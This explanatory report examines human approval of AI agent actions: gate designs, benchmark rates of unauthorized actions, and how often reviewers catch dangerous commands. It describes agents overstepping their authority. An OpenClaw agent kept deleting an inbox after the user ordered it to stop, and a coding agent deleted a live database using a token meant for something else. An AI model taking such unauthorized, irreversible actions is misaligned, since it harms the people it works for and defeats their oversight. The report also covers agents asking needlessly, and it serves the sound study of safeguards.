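# Human review of consequential AI agent actions: sampling, cost and the move to full autonomy

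## What does it mean for a person to confirm an agent's action?

Human review of agent actions is a safeguard in which a person checks what an AI system is about to do, or has just done, on someone's behalf. An agent that picks the wrong recipient may have sent the email before anyone can correct it, whereas a reader can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer. In a consensus report on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe agents' direct effect on connected systems as an important difference from earlier generative AI, and they list human oversight among ten principles for managing the risks.

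An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe each pass through the loop as planning how to make progress, acting with the available tools and observing the outcome. The model does the planning. A surrounding program, which they call the harness, turns the model's output into operations on real systems and feeds the outcome back to the model. The harness can also contain approval checkpoints, where an operation waits until a person approves it.

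A tool call is a request the agent makes to a program or service, such as "find order 4417" or "send this email". Some calls only fetch information. Others need write access, which is permission to change the system they reach. These calls can have side effects, which are changes that remain after the call has finished.

Suppose an online kitchenware shop uses an agent to handle its customer email. The agent can read and send messages, look up and edit records in the customer database, and issue refunds through a payment service. A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order, checks the refund policy, refunds the $60, marks the order as refunded and emails the customer to say so. These are five tool calls, and the last three have side effects. The database entry is easy to correct, but the refund and the email are consequential actions, meaning tool calls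 that change something outside the agent and are hard or impossible to undo.

### Sorting the actions

Whether a person should see one of this agent's actions before it is carried out depends mostly on whether the company can undo the action, how much it affects and who outside the company sees the result.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | How much does it affect? | Who outside sees it? |
|---|---|---|---|
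| Look up an order | Nothing to undo | Nothing | Nobody |
| Save a draft reply | Yes | One unsent message | Nobody |
| Change a delivery address | Yes, until the parcel leaves | One order | Nobody at first |
| Send a reply | No | One customer | That customer |
| Refund $60 | Only if the customer pays it back | $60 | That customer |
| Delete a customer record | Only from a backup | One customer's whole history | Nobody at first |
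| Email the full customer list | No | Every customer | Every customer |

An action can rate high in one column and low in another. Deleting a record is nearly permanent but nobody outside notices, while a reply is permanent and visible but usually minor. Timing also matters, because a wrong address takes a few keystrokes to fix on Monday, but by Wednesday the parcel is lost. Repetition matters as well. A $60 refund is minor and a fault that issues 500 of them is not, although each refund looks the same to the person who approves it.

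The same request can lead to a safe action or an unsafe one. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, describes a user who asks an agent to tidy up the generated files among their downloads. Moving a thumbnail image to the trash is a fair reading of the request, and the user has 30 days to recover it. Permanently deleting the image is much harder to justify from the same words. Similarly, when a customer writes "please take me off your list", the kettle company's agent can untick a box in the database or delete the customer's record along with the order history and the warranty. A reviewer who saw only the request could not tell which action the agent would take, so the reviewer needs to check the tool call.

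Pochampally built 48 pairs of scenarios, each designed to differ in one feature, which could be stakes, reversibility, visibility to other people, or scope, meaning whether the user asked for the action. For example, the same calendar edit follows either "Move Project Sync to 3 PM" or a request to look for conflicts and report them. Ten language models judged the proposed actions. They chose to go ahead less often when the action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model, but visibility made almost no difference. These effect sizes are rough, because the pairs for each feature come from only three families of situations and some change more than one thing at once. Still, a deployer who cares about what customers see has reason to set a rule for visible actions rather than rely on the model's judgment.

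People also disagree about where to draw the line. Three computer-science students labelled all 156 scenarios in the benchmark, and all three agreed on 79, about half. I would not put much weight on a sample of three, but the disagreement is not surprising.

 The benchmark leaves room for exactly this sort of case, where a delegation is vague and a sensible person could go either way.

In the strict sense, a person confirms an agent's action by saying yes to one particular tool call, with its amount and recipient filled in, before it runs. An agent that stops to ask may be seeking permission ("May I refund this order?") or a missing fact ("Which of your two orders arrived broken?"). Pochampally separates the two because they call for different fixes, and the results support this. When a model had asked a simple permission question, a plain "yes" settled the matter 97.5% of the time, but it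 did so far less often when the question mixed the two.

### Forms of review

A confirmation gate holds an action until a reviewer approves it. The strictest arrangement gates every action. Anthropic's browser agent needs this level of approval on certain websites, according to the company's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*. A looser version lets the agent read freely but gates every write. Mistral's agent, for example, stops before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system, according to the company's *Safety and approvals*. Under this rule, a person at the kettle company would have to approve every reply. Repeated requests cause approval fatigue, a decline in the reviewer's attention.

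The alternative is to gate some classes of action and let the rest run. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, proposes a baseline with three tiers:

- Read-only operations run without approval.
- Low-risk writes need one reviewer.
- Financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which may mean several reviewers or a separate channel.

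Escalation means passing an action to a person instead of letting it run. AWS wants fixed rules to decide which actions to escalate, with a language model giving at most a second opinion, because a model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent may put an action in the wrong tier.

Class gates tend to loosen through standing approvals, where a reviewer approves a pattern in advance and later actions that fit it proceed without individual review. The pattern can be narrow, such as "Refund up to $20 for breakages", or wide, such as "Approve all refunds". AWS advises against issuing wide approvals at all, since they effectively remove human oversight from the whole class.

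A company can also let actions run by default after a delay. For example, the agent queues a refund to go out in an hour, and anyone watching the queue can cancel it before then. The "undo send" button in email programs works the same way. If nobody looks, the delayed refund goes out, whereas a gate would hold it until someone approved it. A gate becomes a delay if someone carelessly sets it to approve requests automatically when the reviewer doesn't answer in time. AWS recommends that the system instead pass the request to someone else or fall back on a safe default, typically blocking the operation.

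In after-the-fact review, a person inspects an action that the agent has already carried out, so the review cannot prevent that action. It can limit the damage if the action is reversible and the reviewer catches it in time, as with the wrong address on Monday. If the agent has emailed the wrong person, the reviewer can discover the mistake but not undo it. Review can also help prevent future mistakes. For example, if a reviewer finds that the agent pays twice whenever a customer writes twice, the company can fix the problem.

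Any of these can cover a sample instead of every action. The sampling rate is the share of actions, overall or within a class, that a person reviews. If the agent issues 1,000 refunds a week and a person reviews a random 50, the rate is 5%. Even if the person reviewed them before the money left and never missed a mistake, the review would stop only about 5% of the bad refunds. A low-rate sample is therefore mainly useful for learning how the agent behaves. When the rate is zero, with no approval required beforehand and no routine inspection afterwards, the agent operates with full autonomy.

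Only a gate or a watched delay, then, can stop a particular harm, and only if the reviewer recognises it.

### Who gives the approval

In many consumer products, the user approves the work of their own agent. Companies can instead employ a separate reviewer, who works through a queue of requests from agents that other people started. AWS recommends a prompt inside the application when the end user is also the approver. When the reviewer has a separate role, it recommends a workflow that pauses and notifies someone elsewhere.

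A user knows what they meant and can see at once if the agent has chosen the wrong Maria from the address book, but they also want the task finished. A separate reviewer has no such stake and can learn the company's rules, but has to work out what the user wanted from whatever the system shows. AWS considers it a common mistake to show only the proposed action, without the agent's reasoning, the data behind it or the likely consequences, because review then becomes a formality. For example, a reviewer can hardly answer "Refund $60 to customer 4417?" without seeing the complaint, the policy and the customer's earlier refunds.

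The kettle company has another problem, because its agent is talking to the customer. Asking the customer to confirm the refund would catch a misread order number but would do little about an overpayment, which the customer has every reason to accept. To protect the company, approval has to come from someone responsible for its money. Some products hand the decision to an automated reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies actions in the user's place.

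### How products have divided actions

Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser by looking at the screen and clicking, had an early and well-documented scheme for confirming actions. The *Operator System Card* (2025) sorts tasks and actions by how severe the possible harm is and how easily it can be reversed. Users had to confirm purchases, emails and the deletion of calendar events. The agent was meant to refuse some tasks, such as buying or selling stocks. On sensitive sites such as email services, it ran in "watch mode", which paused the work whenever the user became inactive or left the page. *Introducing Operator* also describes a takeover mode for passwords and payment details, in which the user typed the information and the agent collected none of it.

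Before adding these safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 prompts that resembled likely uses and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. The user could have reversed eight within minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrong item in a food order and a reminder to take medication set for the wrong date. The reminder is hard to place in any classification because it is private, easy to edit and involves no money, but could still hurt someone who relied on it.

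On 607 tasks that called for a confirmation, the finished model asked 92% of the time on average. A later version reached 94%, and OpenAI found that it asked in every financial transaction in the test set. These figures don't measure whether a user, once asked, would have noticed the mistake. OpenAI also estimated that confirmations reduce risk by roughly 90%. If this estimate and the 92% figure are both taken at face value, users must stop about 98% of the mistakes they see (0.90 ÷ 0.92), which is a demanding assumption about people clicking through prompts.

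OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT agent, which has since closed too, and the *ChatGPT agent* help page now directs users to ChatGPT Work. OpenAI has kept the division of actions. According to its *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the current browser asks before actions that could be hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal or other real-world commitment, and permission to visit a website does not count as permission to buy something there. For connected apps, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four increasingly permissive settings: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow everything. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, use read-only tools for the background research they start themselves. Users can write rules that block an action or require approval for it,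 and they must change passwords themselves.

Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for companies that build their own agents, offered two kinds of human validation. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* illustrates them with an agent that books employees' time off. The agent can look up a leave balance without approval, but it should wait for approval before booking, changing or cancelling leave, because those actions alter a database. With "user confirmation", the employee sees the proposed function and its values and answers yes or no. With "return of control", the agent hands the prepared request back to the application, which shows the employee an editable form and carries out the final version itself. An employee who notices that the leave starts on a Sunday can then correct the date without starting again. At the kettle company, a clerk could refuse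 a $60 refund under user confirmation, or change it to $45 under return of control.

Values that the user edits don't go back to the agent. If the agent checks a request for three days' leave against a balance of five, and the employee then changes the three to 100, the application's own checks have to stop the request. Return of control also takes more work to build, and it applies to a whole group of actions, whereas developers can switch on user confirmation for a single function. Amazon has since renamed the service Agents Classic and closed it to new customers from July 30, 2026. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode* points them to a successor, AgentCore.

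Operator and Bedrock differ most in what makes the agent stop. OpenAI trained Operator's model to recognise risky moments and ask the user for confirmation, but in the first test the model failed to do so about 8% of the time. In Bedrock, the developer decides in advance which functions need confirmation. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* specifies that the function runs if the user responds CONFIRM and does not run if the user responds DENY. This check does not depend on the model's judgment, but it applies equally to a request for half a day's leave and a request for a month's, and it does not cover functions the developer forgot to mark.

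## How often do agents take actions their users would not have approved?

A confirmation gate is worth having only if the agent sometimes proposes something its user would refuse. The base rate, meaning the share of proposed actions that the user would not have approved, is hard to determine. Published figures range from 0% to 79%, largely because researchers count different things. Some count single actions, some count tasks in which at least one action went wrong, and some count whole working sessions.

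Suppose 1% of the consequential actions the kettle company's agent proposes are bad, meaning the company would have refused them. A typical complaint involves two consequential actions, the refund and the email. If mistakes are independent, the share of tasks with at least one bad action is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the share of actions that are bad and *n* is the number of actions in a task. For the kettle company, that is 2% of complaints. On a day with 100 complaints, and so 200 consequential actions, the chance of at least one bad action is 87%. All three percentages describe the same agent, but a clerk who approves actions one at a time sees the 1% rate.

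Real mistakes are not independent, because one misunderstanding can cause hundreds of bad actions in a row. This happened in the first of two well-documented incidents from 2026.

### Two deletions

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw, an agent running on her own Mac mini, to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced. The agent had worked this way on a small test inbox for weeks.

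Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the agent's software replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary because the model can take in only so much text at once. The summary left out her instruction to wait. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the full conversation stays on disk, so the instruction probably still existed on the Mac mini, but the model no longer received it.

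When the agent began deleting emails, Yue messaged it from her phone. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing, at 6:01 she told it not to, and by 6:03 she had written "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands to clear out everything old until she ran to the computer and killed the processes. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the agent had deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails. Yue called it a "rookie mistake". She had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but could not say whether she had missed one.

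OpenClaw has an enforced approval gate that would very probably have saved the inbox. With approvals switched on, any command outside a list of permitted commands waits for the user and does not run if the user denies it, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*. If the software cannot reach anyone to ask, it blocks the command by default. These settings are stored in a file on the computer, so compaction does not affect them. Yue's agent searched the inbox with a command-line mail program, and the gate could still have let the deletions through if the list permitted the whole program rather than only its search function. Yue's posts don't give her settings. Three months later, OpenClaw still described running commands without approval as the default.

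The second incident took nine seconds and happened on April 24, 2026, at PocketOS, a company whose software handles bookings and payments for car rental firms. A coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it ran into mismatched login details, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. Jer Crane, who runs PocketOS, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent used an access token from an unrelated file. His team had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions.

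The volume held the live customer database. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane restored a backup that was three months old and spent the day helping the firms rebuild the rest from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the company later recovered the data. Crane writes that every Railway token carries full access, whereas Abdelwahab writes that narrower ones existed but that Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious.

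Crane emphasizes a written "confession" in which the agent lists the rules it broke. A language model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible explanation, so the text is better evidence of which rules the agent had than of why it acted. Even as evidence of the rules, it fits Crane's argument poorly. The rule it quotes forbids destructive "git commands", meaning commands to the program that tracks versions of code, so it does not literally cover deleting a volume at a hosting company, even though that is far worse.

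Whether a gate would have stopped this deletion depends on where the gate was. A gate inside Cursor would have shown someone a command containing the volume's ID, a string of letters and digits with no sign that it referred to the live database. A busy person might well have approved it. A gate at Railway would have worked whichever program sent the request, as long as the owner had to confirm deletions through a channel the agent could not use. Railway already delayed deletions made in its dashboard by 48 hours, during which the user could undo them. Requests sent directly by a program were not delayed, but Railway has since extended the delay to them.

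### Rates in tests and in ordinary use

Neither incident gives a rate, since nobody knows how many inboxes and login problems similar agents have handled without trouble. Tests can, because the number of runs is known. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and expanded them into AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks in areas from travel to healthcare. They ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. The agent did something outside its authority in 19.2% of the runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% for the best configuration to 26.6% for the worst.

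For each task, the researchers wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the job, and one or more specific actions the user had not authorised. A run counts as a violation if the agent takes any of those actions, whether or not harm follows. In one task, the user asks the agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult a forum. The agent finds the fix but posts sensitive code on the forum from the user's account. A language model judged the runs and agreed with a human judge on 97 of the 100 that both examined.

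Agents committed violations in 19.1% of the runs they completed, almost exactly the overall rate, so users could not tell from a successful result whether the agent had stayed within bounds. Extra reasoning made no difference to the violation rate on average. The agents were also not clearly more cautious when the unauthorised action would do direct harm. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in this respect, they took the action in 17.9% of runs where it would do direct harm and 20.8% of runs where it would not, a difference that could be due to chance.

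Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of every five tasks they delegate. That rate holds for the study's tasks but is probably much too high for ordinary ones. Every task is based on a case where an agent overstepped, and each includes some pressure to overstep again, such as a vaguely worded request or a permitted route that takes longer than a forbidden shortcut. In 118 of the 286 tasks, the pressure is malicious, meaning a third party has planted misleading material. Removing those tasks would not lower the rate, because in matched pairs the agents overstepped more often under everyday pressures (23.5%) than under malicious ones (17.6%). The test environment also gives agents the access they need to take the forbidden action, which a real company might have withheld.

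Other features of the test tend to make it understate how often agents overstep. The judge counts only the actions on the list, so an agent that oversteps in an unexpected way passes. Runs last at most about five minutes, and an agent that works for an afternoon has many more chances to go wrong.

In tests of coding agents, the design of the test can greatly affect the result. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that spelled out what the agent was allowed to do with otherwise matching prompts that did not. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, overstepped in 17.1% of cases without the explicit permissions and 0.0% with them. In *SNARE* (2026), 19.51% of harmless requests led to unauthorised extra actions, but the researchers had assembled the scenarios to provoke such actions. That rate is close to AuthorizationBench's 19.2% by coincidence, since either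 team could have had a different rate by writing easier or harder tasks.

Measured rates depend just as much on what counts as a violation. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs on file-management tasks and created unrequested test or draft scripts in up to 79% of runs, where each figure is the worst result among the agents. Changes to the parts of a program that other programs rely on stayed below 5% in almost all cases. Many programmers wouldn't mind a stray test script, so the 79% figure is a poor measure of how often a user would have refused.

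There is less evidence from ordinary use, and it is measured in different units. In the real coding sessions that make up *SWE-chat* (2026), users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns (a turn is one exchange between user and agent). They pushed back on its response after about 46% of their prompts. Much of that pushback presumably concerns code that didn't work rather than actions taken without permission, so 46% is far too high an estimate of how often agents take unapproved actions. Interruptions are closer to what an approval gate would catch, but people interrupt for other reasons too, and they can't interrupt an action they haven't noticed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 6.3% of sessions included a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, but this figure covers only manually approved sessions that Anthropic's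 safety systems had already flagged.

None of these figures is a base rate per action, but running the formula for tasks backwards gives a rough estimate. If each AuthorizationBench run contained ten tool calls, a violation in 19.2% of runs would mean that about 2.1% of calls were bad. With 20 calls per run, it would be 1.1%. A company that requires approval only for calls that change something would see a higher rate among the calls it reviews. If three of the ten calls were of this kind and included all the violations, 6.9% of the reviewed calls would be bad. The numbers of calls are my assumptions, and the benchmark's tasks make violations unusually tempting. For routine work with clear instructions, a base rate below 1% of actions seems more likely than not, but a deployer would be unwise to rely on that without measuring.

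### Can agents decide for themselves when to ask?

If only one action in a hundred is bad, people would have the least to review if the agent recognised that one and asked about it. In AuthorizationBench, agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs, and these runs contained a violation 14.0% of the time, against 21.6% for the rest. The difference is somewhat encouraging, but it does not show that asking caused the improvement, since a configuration that asks more may also be more careful in other ways. The runs with a question also still contained violations even though the simulated user answered every question at once and refused every unauthorised action the agent proposed. Real users are slower and less consistent.

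DelegationBench, the test by Pochampally that supplied the thumbnail example, more closely examines how models decide whether to ask permission. Besides the 48 matched pairs, it has 60 scenarios that serve as checks, including some that lack a necessary fact and others that pair alarming words with harmless consequences or harmless words with alarming consequences. A model receives an instruction, some context and one proposed action, then chooses whether to act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. The ten models judged every scenario five times, for a total of 7,800 judgments.

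The three student annotators produced a majority verdict on 149 of the 156 scenarios. They would have acted in 69 of them and held back in 80, nearly always to ask permission. Measured against those verdicts, the models made mistakes in both directions. This is how half of them did:

| Model | Acted where the annotators would have held back | Held back where the annotators would have acted |
|---|---|---|
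| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% |

The ten models differ much more in how often they acted without permission (first column) than in how often they held back needlessly (second column). The first rate nearly triples from the top of the table to the bottom, while the second stays between 20% and 30% of cases. A company that swaps one model for another could therefore end up with far more unapproved actions and about as many unnecessary questions as before.

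Agreement with the annotators is a poor sign of judgment, because a model could earn a respectable score just by reacting to certain words. Pochampally wrote a crude rule under which an agent asks first if the scenario contains particular words, such as ones that suggest risk. The rule matched the annotators on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did. The comparison is deliberately unfair, because Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios. But the rule's answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, so it usually gave the same verdict whether or not, for example, the user could undo the deletion.

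The models' answers also depended on how the question was worded. When Pochampally presented the same decisions in five equivalent formats, the share of cases in which a model chose to act varied by 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8, the least of any model, and by 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B, the most.

In a follow-up, Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks that the models had to carry out with simulated tools, instead of showing them a proposed action to judge. The models could ask the user a question at any point, but every model asked less often than it had when judging the same scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had agreed with the annotators more than any other model, chose to ask permission in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of the tasks with a question. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rate fell from 40.0% to 6.7%.

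A model free to choose its own action might pick a milder one that needs no permission, but this probably explains only part of the drop. Depending on the model, 60% to 84% of the tasks ended up using the tool from the original scenario, and two human reviewers who checked a sample estimated that roughly 95% of those calls did what the scenario had proposed. The two set-ups also differ in several other ways. For example, the judging version lists "ask permission" among the answers, while the working version never mentions permission. That reminder may account for most of a model's caution, but the experiment can't separate its effect from those of the other differences.

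A developer can do better by training for particular cases, as OpenAI did with Operator, whose model asked for confirmation in 92% of the tasks that called for it. Pochampally gave three of the models written policies that settled each case, and they decided correctly at least 97% of the time. Their only errors were a handful of unnecessary questions. Together with Qu and colleagues' 0.0%, this suggests that vague instructions cause much of the trouble and that writing the rules down would reduce it.

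### A rule in the prompt and a gate in the software

Yue did write the rule down, but the model read it as text along with the emails, the earlier conversation and the rest of its context. The model's next tool call depended on all of that text, and the harness carried out the call without checking it against her instruction. Once the instruction disappeared from the context, the rule no longer had any effect. VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, a guide by one of OpenClaw's maintainers, warns that "Prompts aren't enforcement." It advises users to put lasting rules in files that survive compaction, which helps prevent the rules from being lost but does not enforce them.

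Even when a rule stays in view, it can conflict with another rule or fail to cover the case. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a one-page file of rules, two of which turned out to conflict. One was to do exactly what the task asked, and the other was to add a safeguard against processing the same request twice. Three agents stuck to the task. The fourth, OpenAI's Codex CLI, added the safeguard, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Dhuri hadn't planned the conflict, and people who write rules seldom foresee how two of them will interact. PocketOS had the other problem, because its rule was about git commands and the agent was about to delete a volume.

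A gate works at a later stage, on the tool call itself, so it holds a deletion for approval regardless of the model's context or reasoning. OpenClaw's gate also ties the approval to the exact command, so if the command changes after the user receives the request, the software refuses to run it.

Dhuri also tested this, with a filter between the agents and a mock online service. In 90 steps with the filter on, one of the three agents tested this way made forbidden requests in five steps, three without the rules file and two with it. The filter blocked them all. When Dhuri ran the agents with a neutral file and no filter, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. The study is small, and Dhuri, its only author, reports that a script error kept the filter on in every run meant to test the rules file alone, so it can't show whether the rules reduced the attempts.

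However, the software has to recognise the action, and every route to the action has to pass through the software. Railway had a delay on one route but not on another.

### What users report

Agents can also ask too often, and requiring approval for every write guarantees that they will. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and Georgia Tech, provides some evidence on whether people are bothered more by agents that ask too often or by agents that act without asking. The researchers searched 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities about AI and sorted the complaints about delegated work into 23 kinds of failure. They found 276 reports of an agent that took a consequential step without asking and 81 of an agent that asked when it should have carried on. Another 498 reports described work outside the scope of the task.

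These counts do not show how common the failures are. People post about what annoyed or alarmed them, and few would write a post about an agent asking one unnecessary question. The model that sorted the posts also missed about a third of the failures that human readers identified. Mittal and colleagues checked the counts against a survey of 73 experienced users, who read descriptions of five kinds of failure and said whether they had experienced them. The failures' ranking by number of Reddit posts had almost no correlation with their ranking by how many users had experienced them (0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement). The 4,367 posts that describe a failure are 2.7% of the total, but this does not mean that agents fail 2.7% of the time.

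The survey suggests that users mind an agent acting without permission much more than they mind it asking needlessly. They rated needless asking 1.93 out of 5 for severity, among the mildest of the 23 failures, while acting without permission was among those they considered serious. They rated bypassing a security control the most severe, at 4.24. A deployer who limits questions to avoid complaints is therefore protecting users from something they consider a minor failure, at least when it happens once. The scenario described a single unneeded question, so the rating doesn't measure how users feel about repeated ones.

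Users who had experienced a failure also tended to choose a weaker remedy than people who had only imagined it. Their most common response was to rewrite the agent's instructions, while the other group was more inclined to restrict its permissions. However, permissions did feature prominently among the proposed fixes for failures of authority.

Participants tended to rate the more severe of the 23 kinds of failure as harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between severity and noticeability. They rated acting without permission as both severe and hard to notice. If that is right, reports and interruptions both undercount the actions that matter most, because a user who never learns of a deletion won't stop it or post about it. But participants only rated how noticeable a failure would be, and nobody tested whether they would notice it. People who had experienced a failure rated it as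 easier to notice and less severe than other participants did, so part of the correlation may arise because unfamiliar failures seem both more severe and harder to notice.

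## How well do people catch a bad action when asked to approve it?

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of bad actions shown to them that they stop. In August 2026 Anthropic published a directly measured catch rate of 13.6% for people using Claude Code. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being tested. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

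Of the testers, 143 refused the command and 910 approved it. Auto mode, the company's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. In 800 cases auto mode blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in 6 cases the tester refused one that auto mode allowed. Those figures are enough to fill in the rest of the comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
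| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check on auto mode, because they rarely caught the commands it missed. They refused 5% of the commands that auto mode allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so the commands that auto mode missed were harder for people to catch too. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than auto mode stopped alone.

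The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Anthropic's article does not explain how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If faster clickers reached their 50th prompt more often, some of the drop reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue. Even if fatigue caused the whole drop, it is the smaller part of the problem, because testers already approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on.

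### How far the result carries

With this many testers, chance would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is how closely the testers resemble people protecting their own files.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, which probably lowered the figure. A tester who approved deleting a database in a test environment may have reasoned, correctly, that no real database was at risk. Refusing a command would also have slowed the coding work that testers thought the study was about. A developer at PocketOS, where an agent deleted the live database, would have had more reason to read a command before approving it.

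The study also leaves out trained reviewers who have time, background information and no other job. Anthropic appears to believe that such reviewers do better. Its earlier engineering article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, concedes that switching to the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. In the August announcement, Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

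Other features of the test probably raised the catch rate. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the PocketOS deletion would have been hard to recognise on screen. People also tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated. Each tester met a dangerous command within a single session, while a real user may go weeks without one. Keeping the swap rare and unannounced made the test more realistic, since a warning would have raised the catch rate and real bad actions come without one.

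Anthropic published these results a week before it began making auto mode the default on most of its individual and team plans, so it had an interest in the comparison. That is no reason to doubt the counts, but it matters for the choice of commands, which the article doesn't list. Auto mode is designed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, so a test made up of such commands would favor it. The study also doesn't report a false alarm rate (the share of acceptable actions that a reviewer blocks) for either side, even though a reviewer who refused everything would have caught 100% of the bad commands.

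The 13.6% figure is therefore a believable estimate for people who click through prompts in the middle of other work with little at stake, but a poor one for clerks who check payments for a living.

### Approval rates in ordinary use

Outside the experiment, people rarely refuse an action. Users accepted 93% of Claude Code permission prompts according to the engineering article, and by August Anthropic's figure was 97%. The company infers that many users approve by reflex. That may well be true, but an approval rate can't establish it, because attentive reviewers would also approve nearly everything if nearly every action were acceptable.

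The share of prompts that a reviewer refuses is *bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*, where *b* is the base rate of bad actions, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. Suppose 1% of proposed actions are bad. One reviewer catches all of them and needlessly refuses 2% of the others, while a second catches 13.6% and needlessly refuses 2.9% of the others. Both refuse about 3% of prompts and approve 97%, so the approval rate doesn't show which reviewer is better at catching bad actions. Measuring that requires prompts known to be bad, such as the swapped command. For the same reason, the rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users had grown careless, that the agent had improved, or that the mix of prompts had changed.

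Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of those plans. Anthropic takes the contrast with the 3% rejection rate for commands as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. A plan does arrive when the user is already thinking about the task, and it describes the work in ordinary language, but it also contains more to object to. If a plan involved 16 separate choices and the user had a 3% chance of disliking each, the user would reject 39% of plans without paying any extra attention. Users may also reject a plan just to ask for changes. The 39% shows that people who approve nearly every command will still object to something, but not how often they would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

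### What developers report

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said that after the requests began to look alike, "I stopped caring".

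In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they check more closely when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges. This is sensible, but it only works if reviewers notice that a request is of that kind. In Anthropic's study, 86% of testers approved the swapped command, although every such command was clearly dangerous.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to review its actions much more carefully than other developers do. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved each of seven types of agent action without close review. 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who rely on code review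 will also miss some harms, since a command that reads a password file may leave no trace in the code.

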